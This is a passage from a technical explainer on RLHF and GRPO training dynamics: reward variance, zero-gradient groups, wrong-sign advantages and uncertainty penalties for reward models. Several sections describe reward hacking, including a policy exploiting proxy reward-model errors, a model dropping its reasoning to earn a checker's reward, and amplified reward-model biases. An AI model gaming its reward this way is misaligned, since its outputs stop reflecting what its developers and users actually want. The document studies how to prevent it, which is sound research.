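Best-of-n sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results much better than they predicted PPO results.

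Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. Suppose two outputs, A and B, are equally good. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and a second does the same for B. A policy that produces A 20 per cent of the time and B once in a million samples has a reward variance of 0.64 under the first reward model, but only 0.000004 under the second. For a policy with those probabilities swapped, the variances are swapped too. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large, even between policies that start with the same true reward.

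All these theorems assume exact gradients. The results that compare reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible output to every prompt, so training on one prompt has no effect on the others. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it could improve on a low-variance prompt by learning from others.

### Experiments with reward variance

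Razin, Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions hold for sampled gradients and ordinary language models. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a gold model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in how many training prompts had pairs of the policy's own outputs; the other prompts kept their original answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of outputs for each prompt.

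The researchers put all the reward models on the same scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
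| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The total variance on this scale is 1, so a reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in gold scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and the baseline removes it.

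The proxy trained on none of the policy's outputs had half the reward variance of the proxy trained only on them. Distribution shift can therefore weaken the gradient as well as make scores less accurate. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy first fine-tuned on the preferred UltraFeedback answers, which brought its outputs closer to the original training pairs. The variance was then 0.755 for the proxy trained with the policy's outputs and 0.746 for the one trained without them.

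The researchers trained the policy with each reward model, using a leave-one-out baseline and two outputs per prompt. After half a pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28 with the increase in gold reward. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with that increase, at 0.94.

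These correlations come from only six reward models. One of them was perfectly accurate, but its scores were deliberately compressed a thousandfold on half of the prompts. This nearly removes those prompts from training, so the slow progress with this model is unsurprising and helps to explain the negative correlation for accuracy. The uncompressed gold model is a more natural comparison. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training with a proxy raised the gold reward more than training with the gold model did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

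In four repeats with 1-billion-parameter policies, reward variance still predicted the increase in training reward, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94. Its correlation with the increase in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance therefore seems to predict how fast the training reward will rise much better than it predicts whether the policy will improve.

For the prediction that different policies need different reward models, the researchers tested four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The policies had at most about 3 billion. The table gives the increase in gold reward after training:

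| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** | **0.167** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 | 0.140 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 | 0.094 |

Each of the three 1-billion-parameter policies did best with a different reward model, although the lead for Pythia 1B is smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence from larger policies is weaker. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average for Pythia 2.8B and both 3-billion-parameter Llama policies, and it also had the highest RewardBench score. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs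 and never led to the best gold reward.

### Groups that give no gradient

When the reward is simply pass or fail, one can calculate how often a group provides no gradient. Suppose each output to a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All g outputs in a group pass with probability p^g, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^g. These cannot both happen, so the chance that all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero is

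p^g + (1 − p)^g

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) also gives a formula for the average variance within a group of g samples, each of which passes with probability p. If a share m of the group passes, the variance is m(1 − m). The average of m is p, and the average of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the expected variance is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

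| Pass rate p | Expected variance, g = 8 | Chance of no gradient, g = 8 | Chance of no gradient, g = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.8% | almost 0 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 99 per cent of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 1 per cent of the time, but the policy has little left to learn from the easy prompt.

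Larger groups give a gradient more often, but they require more samples. Half of the groups give no gradient when p is about 0.69/g, an approximation that holds for small p. This threshold is 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.042 for groups of 16, so doubling the group size only halves it. At p = 0.01, half of the groups contain a passing output only once the group size reaches 69.

The pass rate in the formula is the rate for one prompt. If a policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5, but no group gives a gradient. Because the function is convex, using the average pass rate underestimates the share of groups with no gradient unless all prompts are equally hard.

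Aphale and Liu used the formula to interpret a training failure on programming tasks. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model between 1.0 and 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. More supervised training raised the initial pass rate from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent, but it lowered the highest chance of solving a problem within ten attempts during GRPO from 80.6 to 48.1 per cent. In one run of the most heavily fine-tuned version, the pass rate had fallen to 2 per cent by step 200. At that rate, the formula gives an 85 per cent chance that a group provides no gradient.

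Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a short supervised phase increases reward variance. The Qwen result suggests that too much supervised training can undo this benefit. But groups without a gradient cannot explain the whole decline, because the most heavily fine-tuned version began with a pass rate well above the threshold, and a missing gradient would leave the policy unchanged, not make it worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and momentum left over from earlier updates may cause further damage. In another test, they changed the supervised training to make the model's predictions less concentrated. The initial pass rate rose to 60 per cent, where the formula predicts hardly any groups without a gradient if the prompts are similar, yet the best GRPO result in that single run was only 21.4 per cent.

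### Dividing by a tiny standard deviation

A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. A group of similar outputs might instead receive scores of 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are 0, +0.01, −0.01 and 0, so the group contributes very little to the update.

The standard form of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.007, so the advantages become 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. These small differences now affect the update as much as large ones would, whether they reflect quality or error.

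Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to true quality. If the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, quality accounts for only 1 per cent. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation rescales quality and error together, so these percentages stay the same, but it gives the group whose scores vary almost entirely because of error as much influence as the other group.

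The consequences depend on whether the errors follow a pattern. Errors that favour one feature in one group and a different feature in the next largely cancel over many prompts. But if the reward model consistently gives an extra 0.01 to answers that end with an offer of further help, the errors add up. That preference would be negligible beside real differences in quality, but the division turns it into a full-sized advantage on every prompt where the answers are otherwise equal.

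### Wrong signs

For a small step of size η, the update from a single output with advantage A changes that output's log probability by about η · A · ‖∇log π‖². The squared length is never negative, so the sign of A decides whether the output becomes more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that overoptimisation often results from wrong signs, and its method gives less weight to outputs whose advantage would change sign after a small change in the reward model.

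One wrong score can affect the signs of several outputs because they share a baseline. In the following group, the reward model overrates the worst output by 6 points and scores the rest correctly:

| Output | True reward | Correct advantage | Score | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.5 | 7 | +3 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 3 | +0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 4 | +1.5 | 4 | 0 |

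The update makes A, the worst output, more likely. It makes C less likely, although C is better than average and correctly scored, and it does not directly make D, the best output, more likely. In a group of four, overrating A by e points raises A's advantage by 3e/4 and lowers each of the others by e/4. The advantages of A and C both change sign once e exceeds 2, and D's falls to zero at e = 6. Dividing by the standard deviation or using a leave-one-out baseline would change the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

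Advantages can have the wrong sign even when the ranking is perfect. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 put the four outputs in the right order, but their mean is 4, so C's advantage is −1. This error does less harm because the update still favours the best output.

The formula describes each output's update separately. In a neural network the outputs share parameters, so an output with a positive advantage can still become less likely if the updates from other outputs outweigh its own.

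More samples cannot correct a wrong sign. In the earlier noisy example, an explanation truly adds one point and the exact gradient is 0.25. Suppose a faulty reward model instead takes off 0.4 points for an explanation, which changes the expected gradient to −0.10. The table shows how often the estimate would favour explanations in each case, assuming normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 per sample:

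| Samples per update | Correct scores | Faulty scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% |
| 400 | 84% | 34% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2% |

With one sample per update, the two reward models are nearly indistinguishable, and the policy drifts almost at random. With 10,000 samples, the faulty reward model moves the policy away from explanations in about 98% of updates.

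## Measurements of the gradient in training runs

A researcher can measure the noise in a gradient estimate by freezing a policy, computing the gradient several times from fresh samples and checking how well the results agree. When rewards are pass or fail, the researcher can also use a training log to count the groups that gave no reward gradient.

### Agreement between gradient estimates

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured this agreement for policies that controlled simulated robots. They trained the policies with PPO and its predecessor TRPO on tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk. The simulator computed the reward, so there were no reward-model errors.

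At several stages of training, the researchers computed ten gradient estimates from the same policy and averaged the cosine similarity between them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They also compared the estimates with a nearly exact gradient, computed from ten million state-action pairs. Each pair is one moment in the simulation and the action the policy chose. Standard implementations used about 2,000 pairs per update.

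With 2,000 pairs, the estimates agreed poorly with each other and with the nearly exact gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training, although the policies were still improving and far from the maximum reward. This is partly because pairs from the same episode are correlated, so 2,000 pairs contain far fewer than 2,000 independent samples.

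A policy can learn from such poor estimates because averaging many of them cancels much of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues give their similarities only in plots, so suppose that each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the true gradient and that the noise is independent across estimates. Two estimates would then have a similarity of only about 0.04 with each other, but the average of 100 would have a similarity of about 0.90 with the true gradient. A policy that takes 100 small steps in effect averages the estimates, provided that the true gradient changes little along the way.

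The researchers also examined the baseline, a value network that predicts future reward from the current state. Its predictions were off by about 50 per cent. A more accurate baseline, fitted to five million pairs, reduced the noise much further. At 2,000 pairs, the ordinary value network seemed only slightly better than no baseline, yet policies trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward. Small differences in gradient quality can therefore add up over a run.

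Later in training, PPO's update direction often lowered the true reward, even when the researchers reduced noise by using far more samples than usual. They concluded that PPO's objective, which stands in for the true reward during each update, may be a poor guide to it even when the estimates are accurate.

### Counting groups without a gradient

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the log of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8 per cent) had zero reward variance. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.0 per cent in the middle and 61.8 per cent late.

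The researchers do not define "step", which usually means one parameter update and may cover many groups. Here it probably means a single group. The 9,922 steps contained over 46 million tokens, or about 4,600 each, which would be about 580 tokens per answer in a group of eight. If so, 58.8 per cent of groups gave no reward gradient. If each update combined several groups, far fewer updates had no reward gradient. With 16 independent groups per update, it would have been only about one update in 5,000.

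The count also combines groups whose answers were all right with groups whose answers were all wrong, so a rising share could partly reflect progress.

Even when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the signal is crude, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. Yu and colleagues had a language model split answers to 500 MATH problems into reasoning steps and judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. The model judged 51.5 per cent of the steps in wrong answers to be correct, though they received negative advantages, and 6.6 per cent of the steps in right answers to be wrong, though they received positive ones. These wrong signs are mainly noise, because a sound step can appear in both right and wrong answers, and its average advantage over many samples reflects how much it helps.

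Aphale and Liu estimated that 85 per cent of groups gave no gradient at the worst point in training their most heavily fine-tuned programming model. They did not count these groups in a log, but applied the formula for groups without a gradient to an average pass rate of 2 per cent on 40 test problems. This method understates the share if some problems are harder than others. For example, if the policy solved one of the 40 problems 80 per cent of the time and never solved the others, the average would still be 2 per cent, but about 98 per cent of groups would give no gradient. The share could also be different on the training problems, because the researchers had selected those to be neither too easy nor too hard for a moderately fine-tuned version of the model.

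Aphale and Liu link the failure to overlong supervised training, which had made the model's answers too alike. The entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 0.227 nats after one pass through the supervised data to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, passed 35 to 41 per cent of its attempts after similar supervised training. The formula gives at most about 3 per cent at these pass rates, and all versions of this model improved slightly under GRPO. The contrast between the two models fits the explanation, but they also differ in size, family and initial ability.

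The researchers suggest stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping one of their 400-step runs at step 150 would save 62.5 per cent of its reinforcement learning computation. They chose the threshold using the runs that showed the problem, so it may not suit other models.

### When only the KL penalty remains

If the objective includes a KL penalty, a zero-variance group can still change the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each MATH problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran GRPO on the 190 problems where the answers were all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, although its default coefficient was only 0.001.

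The gradient of the KL penalty is zero while the policy equals the reference policy, because the KL divergence is at its minimum. In an ordinary run, training on other problems moves the policy away from the reference, and the penalty on zero-variance groups pushes it back. This may protect solutions that the policy already produces. On problems that the policy always fails, the penalty pushes it towards a reference policy that may fail them too.

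A rare success can harm training more than no success. If one answer in a group of eight passes, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half the group passes. If the single passing answer was a guess, the update strongly reinforces guessing.

The researchers observed such a failure when they trained a model on a single geometry problem, where it could earn the reward by writing only the answer, with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, the average length of its answers fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. The checker graded the final answer correctly, but the reward did not measure whether the model's method would work on other problems.

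One precaution is to leave out problems that the starting model fails in all eight attempts. Training without them gave slightly higher average scores on five mathematics benchmarks than training on the full set, with 38.1 instead of 37.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47.6 instead of 46.7 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model only on the problems it had failed in all eight attempts lowered its average from 36.1, before any reinforcement learning, to 35.5.

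### Replacing, skipping or stopping groups

Difficulty changes during training, so a selection made in advance soon becomes outdated. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, checks each group after sampling. If all the rewards are equal, it discards the group and samples another prompt. The batch then contains only groups with a reward gradient, but generating the discarded answers still took compute. If a share z of groups has no gradient, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many groups on average, which is 2.4 times at 58.8 per cent and 6.7 times at 85 per cent. Resampling also discards the problems that the policy always fails, so it doesn't help the policy learn to solve them.

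Dropping empty groups without replacing them has a smaller effect. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) explains that outputs with zero advantage still count in the denominator when the algorithm averages over a batch. If half the outputs have zero advantage, the gradient is half as long as it would be without them. Removing them restores its length but adds no information and doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient.

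GRESO, another method, uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will be uninformative, and skips them before sampling any responses. This saves more sampling than DAPO when the prediction is right, but it requires a reward history for each prompt and can skip a prompt that the policy has just become able to solve.

Zhai and Wang instead stop groups of attempts partway through. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent completes through text commands. Each attempt could take up to 30 actions, and generating attempts took about 95 per cent of the training time. In a preliminary sample of 100 groups of eight attempts, all eight failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14.

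After ten actions, the method compares the eight sequences of actions and stops the group if they are nearly identical. On the 100 preliminary groups, this rule would have stopped 21, including 17 of the 39 that had zero variance. The other four were useful groups. All four had started with the same drawer-by-drawer search before their outcomes diverged, so the rule can systematically remove one kind of useful group.

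Over four full training runs, early stopping reduced the total time by 10.7 per cent on average. The success rate on 50 held-out tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher, but this is weak evidence of better learning because it amounts to little more than one task. The method works only on tasks with intermediate actions to compare, so Zhai and Wang do not propose it for ordinary single-answer mathematics problems.

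### Larger groups and more varied answers

For a problem with a 5 per cent pass rate, sampling ten answers instead of eight lowers the chance that none is correct only from 66 to 60 per cent and requires 25 per cent more sampling. Yu and colleagues tried this change with a 3-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 18.1 to 19.1 per cent, but accuracy fell on two of them, and the comparison used a single random seed.

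Another option is to make the answers within a group more varied. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies strong models that already solve most of their training problems. The model generates half of each group by normal sampling. For the other half, it samples the opening normally, then chooses with equal probability among the most likely next tokens that pass a probability threshold. In a group of eight, if one of the four answers generated the second way is wrong and the other seven answers are right, the reward variance is 0.109. It would be zero if all eight were right.

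After training on MATH, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.7 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition problems with this method and 26.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1 per cent with the method and 22.8 per cent with GRPO. The method adds a source of bias, because the update treats the exploratory answers as if the policy had produced them by normal sampling. Liang and colleagues limit this bias by excluding unlikely tokens and clipping the update, but they do not calculate its long-term effect. The method also does not guarantee a gradient, because the exploratory answers may all be right too.

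A developer can also change how much each problem counts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards and a group-mean baseline, a problem's weight in the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes this to √(p(1 − p)). A problem with a 50 per cent pass rate then has about five times the weight of one with a 1 per cent pass rate, instead of about 25 times. Decugis and colleagues report that focusing more on hard problems makes updates more informative but noisier. Changing the weights cannot help when every attempt in a group fails.

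### Learned value functions

GRPO dropped PPO's value network, partly to save memory and computation. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, argue for bringing it back. For a language model, a value function predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. Subtracting this prediction from the actual reward gives each token its own advantage. If answers succeed 90 per cent of the time from a given point, the next token gets an advantage of +0.1 when the answer succeeds and −0.9 when it fails. The method can work with one answer per prompt.

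Venkatraman and colleagues use a simple estimate to explain why much larger groups would probably not match this benefit. With a leave-one-out baseline and K answers, the standard error of the baseline is

√(p(1 − p)/(K − 1))

At p = 0.5, doubling the group from 8 to 16 answers reduces the error in the baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13. If the total number of answers stays the same, it also halves the number of different tasks in the batch. The baseline error is a small part of the noise. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.25, and the baseline error raises the variance of the advantage to 0.286 with eight answers or 0.267 with 16. Doubling the group therefore reduces that variance by only 7 per cent. A larger group also reduces noise by averaging more gradients for the same task, but a method with a value function can use larger groups too.

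A value function helps only if its predictions are accurate. To improve them, the researchers gave the value network information that the policy could not see, such as the correct solution or the other answers in the group with their rewards. This does not bias the policy gradient as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, program inputs and outputs, and Sudoku. The value function with extra information gave the highest training reward in every setting. Without that information, the value function beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on the programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. The extra information helped most on Sudoku, probably because without the completed grid, a network must almost solve the puzzle to judge a move.

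A second method, TETHER, mixes the group mean with an ordinary value function. It starts with the group mean alone and shifts weight to the value function as its predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary value function on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

These comparisons used two or three seeds and measured reward on the training tasks. The value network needs its own processors, and the researchers did not give the group-mean method the same computation. The results therefore do not show whether a value function is the best use of extra hardware. A value function also cannot make a flat objective steeper. On a problem the policy never solves, an accurate value function predicts failure, and the advantages are again close to zero.

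### From checked answers to learned rewards

Most of these language-model runs rewarded answers that a program could check, which largely separates missing and noisy gradients from reward-model error, although the geometry problem shows that the separation is incomplete. Sampling noise would also occur with a learned reward, because it comes from the policy's choice of outputs. A value function could reduce this noise in the same way, but it would learn to predict the proxy reward and would not correct the reward model's bias.

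The counts of zero-variance groups would not carry over directly to runs with a learned reward model, because learned scores rarely tie. A log might show almost no such groups, and a DAPO-style filter, which discards groups with equal rewards, would remove almost nothing. A developer would need to compare the spread of scores in each group with the likely size of the reward model's errors.

Selecting groups with widely spread scores could favour those with the least reliable rewards. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within every group, and that independent reward-model errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on familiar prompts and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. The scores would then have standard deviations of about 0.11 and 0.51, respectively. The filter would favour the unfamiliar prompts, where true quality accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in scores. Sampling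 more varied answers carries a similar risk, because it can produce answers further from the reward model's training data.

Repeating the test by Ilyas and colleagues with a learned reward would measure noise but not bias, because the "true" gradient from ten million pairs would be the proxy reward's gradient. In an experiment with a gold model, researchers could estimate the bias by scoring the same outputs with both the proxy and the gold model and comparing the resulting gradients.

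## How an uncertainty penalty is computed

An uncertainty penalty lowers a reward model's score according to how uncertain that score is, so the policy earns less reward from outputs that the training data cover poorly. Researchers used such penalties in robot control before they applied them to language models.

### A lower bound from robot control

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, because trial and error with a real robot or car can be slow or dangerous. One approach trains a neural network on the recordings to predict what follows each action, then trains the policy inside this learned simulator. The simulator is least accurate in situations that the recordings don't cover, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

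r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under certain conditions, a policy's penalised return in the simulator is provably never higher than its return in the real world. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, for a discount factor γ below 1.

The proof starts with how much a single wrong prediction changes the expected return. Let V(s) be the policy's expected real-world return from state s. After action a in state s, the simulator's predicted distribution of next states differs from the real one. Let G(s, a) be the average of V under the simulator's distribution minus its average under the real one.

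Next, imagine running the policy in the simulator for the first j steps and in the real world from then on, and call the expected return W_j. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the simulated return as j grows. Moving from W_j to W_(j+1) hands one more transition to the simulator, which changes the return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at step j. Adding up all these changes gives

simulated return − real return = Σ γ^(j+1) E[G(s_j, a_j)]

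The states and actions in this sum come from running the policy in the simulator, which costs little. But G depends on V, which nobody knows, so the last step replaces it with a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and c = r_max/(1 − γ). The size of G is then at most c · D(s, a), where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event. If u(s, a) is at least D(s, a) for every state and action, and λ = γc, the penalties cover the whole overestimate:

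real return ≥ Σ γ^j E[r(s_j, a_j) − λu(s_j, a_j)]

For example, let γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, so that c = 10 and λ = 9. The simulator predicts that a robot will stay upright after a leap with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.6. Staying upright gives a return of 10 and falling gives 0, so G is 9 − 6 = 3, and the simulator overestimates the leap's return by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. D is 0.3, so a valid u gives a penalty of at least 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, which removes the overestimate. If u were only 0.1, the penalty would be 0.9, leaving an overestimate of 1.8.

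The guarantee therefore depends on u being large enough everywhere, which a developer can't verify without knowing how the real world behaves. The theoretical λ can also be impractically large. With γ = 0.99 it is 99, so an error of 0.01 at every step subtracts 0.99 from each step's reward, almost the largest possible reward. In their experiments, Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained several simulators, each predicting a spread for the next state, and used the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they tuned λ. The penalty improved the average result in 11 of 12 benchmark settings.

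They also prove a guarantee for the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return. Compared with any other policy π,

real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λU(π)

where U(π) is the discounted total of u along π's path in the simulator. One λU(π) is the penalty on π, and the other allows for the simulator underrating it. If u is small along the paths in the recordings, π̂ should do about as well as the policy that produced them, or better. But it may miss a much better policy that passes through unfamiliar states.

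### The same bound for a learned reward

A language model needs no simulator, since the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. The uncertain part is the learned reward, which makes the bound much simpler. If the score r(x, y) is within u(x, y) of the true reward R(x, y) for every output, then r − u never exceeds R, and for every policy

E[R] ≥ E[r − u]

As before, it isn't enough for u to be accurate on average. In the earlier example of an output with a score of 5 and a true reward of 0, u must be at least 5 for that output, even though the reference policy produces it only once in a thousand samples. A penalty that is the same for every output to a prompt has no effect, because the baseline removes it from the policy gradient.

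The penalty should also respond to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more labels, rather than aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain with unlimited data, for example when labellers split evenly between two equally good answers. Suppose two reward models predict how likely labellers are to prefer answer A to answer B. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the label has a total variance of 0.25. The disagreement between the models, which is epistemic, contributes 0.16 of this, and the label randomness that each model predicts, which is aleatoric, contributes 0.09. If both models predict 0.5, the total variance is again 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric, so there is no reason for a penalty.

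*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, points out that the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for randomness in the labels. Under that formula, each answer has one fixed true score, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic.

### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Training makes the models' scores similar where the data determine the answer, but their random differences can persist elsewhere. The standard deviation of the scores is used as u. Training and running five full models takes about five times as much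 compute as one.

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the scores need a common zero point before they are compared. If one model gives two answers scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11, the models appear to disagree by 10 points on each answer, and the lower score always comes from the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² to the training loss. This pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero, so both models would give about +1 and −1.

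A second problem is that models built from the same pretrained network tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top choices higher than models from different runs did, so an ensemble built from one pretrained model underestimates its uncertainty. Repeating the pretraining takes a lot of compute and still leaves any errors from shared data. If every model scores a worthless answer 4, the standard deviation is zero and there is no penalty.

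An ensemble takes less compute when its members share most of the network. A developer can freeze one language model and train many small scoring networks, called heads, on its hidden states. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads with a loss term that keeps each head close to its random starting point, which preserves their differences. Another method trains several low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights throughout the network. A third method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the hidden state and measures how much the score changes.

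### A Bayesian last layer

A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty if its scoring layer is linear. The score is then θᵀz, where z is the output's hidden state and θ the layer's weights. A Bayesian treatment starts with a Gaussian prior over θ, then approximates the distribution of weights that remain plausible after training by another Gaussian. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty is

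u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = αI + Σ (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the prior. The full formula also gives more weight to pairs whose two members the model gives nearly equal scores. H is large in directions along which many training pairs differed, and only α in directions along which no pair differed.

The uncertainty u can reveal the confusion between accuracy and length described earlier. Suppose z contains only these two features, α = 1, and there are 100 training pairs in which the better answer is one unit higher in both. An answer with one unit of each feature has u = 0.10, while an answer with one unit of length and no accuracy has u = 0.71. The second answer's uncertainty is about seven times higher because length never varied separately from accuracy in the training pairs.

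The method can only measure uncertainty about directions that exist in the hidden state. If the language model represents a careful answer and a padded one almost identically, u will be nearly the same for both. The method needs little extra memory, since for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, H⁻¹ has about 17 million entries, compared with billions of weights in the network.

### Models that output a reward distribution

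Some reward models predict a distribution for each answer instead of a single score. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use two output layers, one for a mean μ and one for a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ is then an average over possible score gaps:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(g)], where g is Gaussian with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

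For a gap of 2, a combined standard deviation of 2 lowers the probability from 0.88 to about 0.78. A large standard deviation therefore reduces the loss when the model ranks a pair wrongly and increases it when the model ranks the pair correctly, so training increases s where the model is often wrong.

This takes only one model, but s may measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* argues that models of this type treat the reward itself as random, so s captures aleatoric uncertainty, which doesn't disappear with more data. s is also a prediction, and the network may get it wrong far from the training data.

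Sun and colleagues define u as the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other recent answers, rather than using s directly. They argue that a large spread matters only when it makes answers hard to tell apart. The overlap was higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on familiar chat data, while an ensemble's disagreement hardly changed.

However, the overlap also shrinks as an answer's mean score moves away from the others. Suppose recent answers all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another answer like them has an overlap of 1, the maximum. If the model overrates an answer, giving it a mean of 4, the overlap is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.54 with a standard deviation of 4. In both cases, the overrated answer would receive a smaller penalty than the ordinary one.

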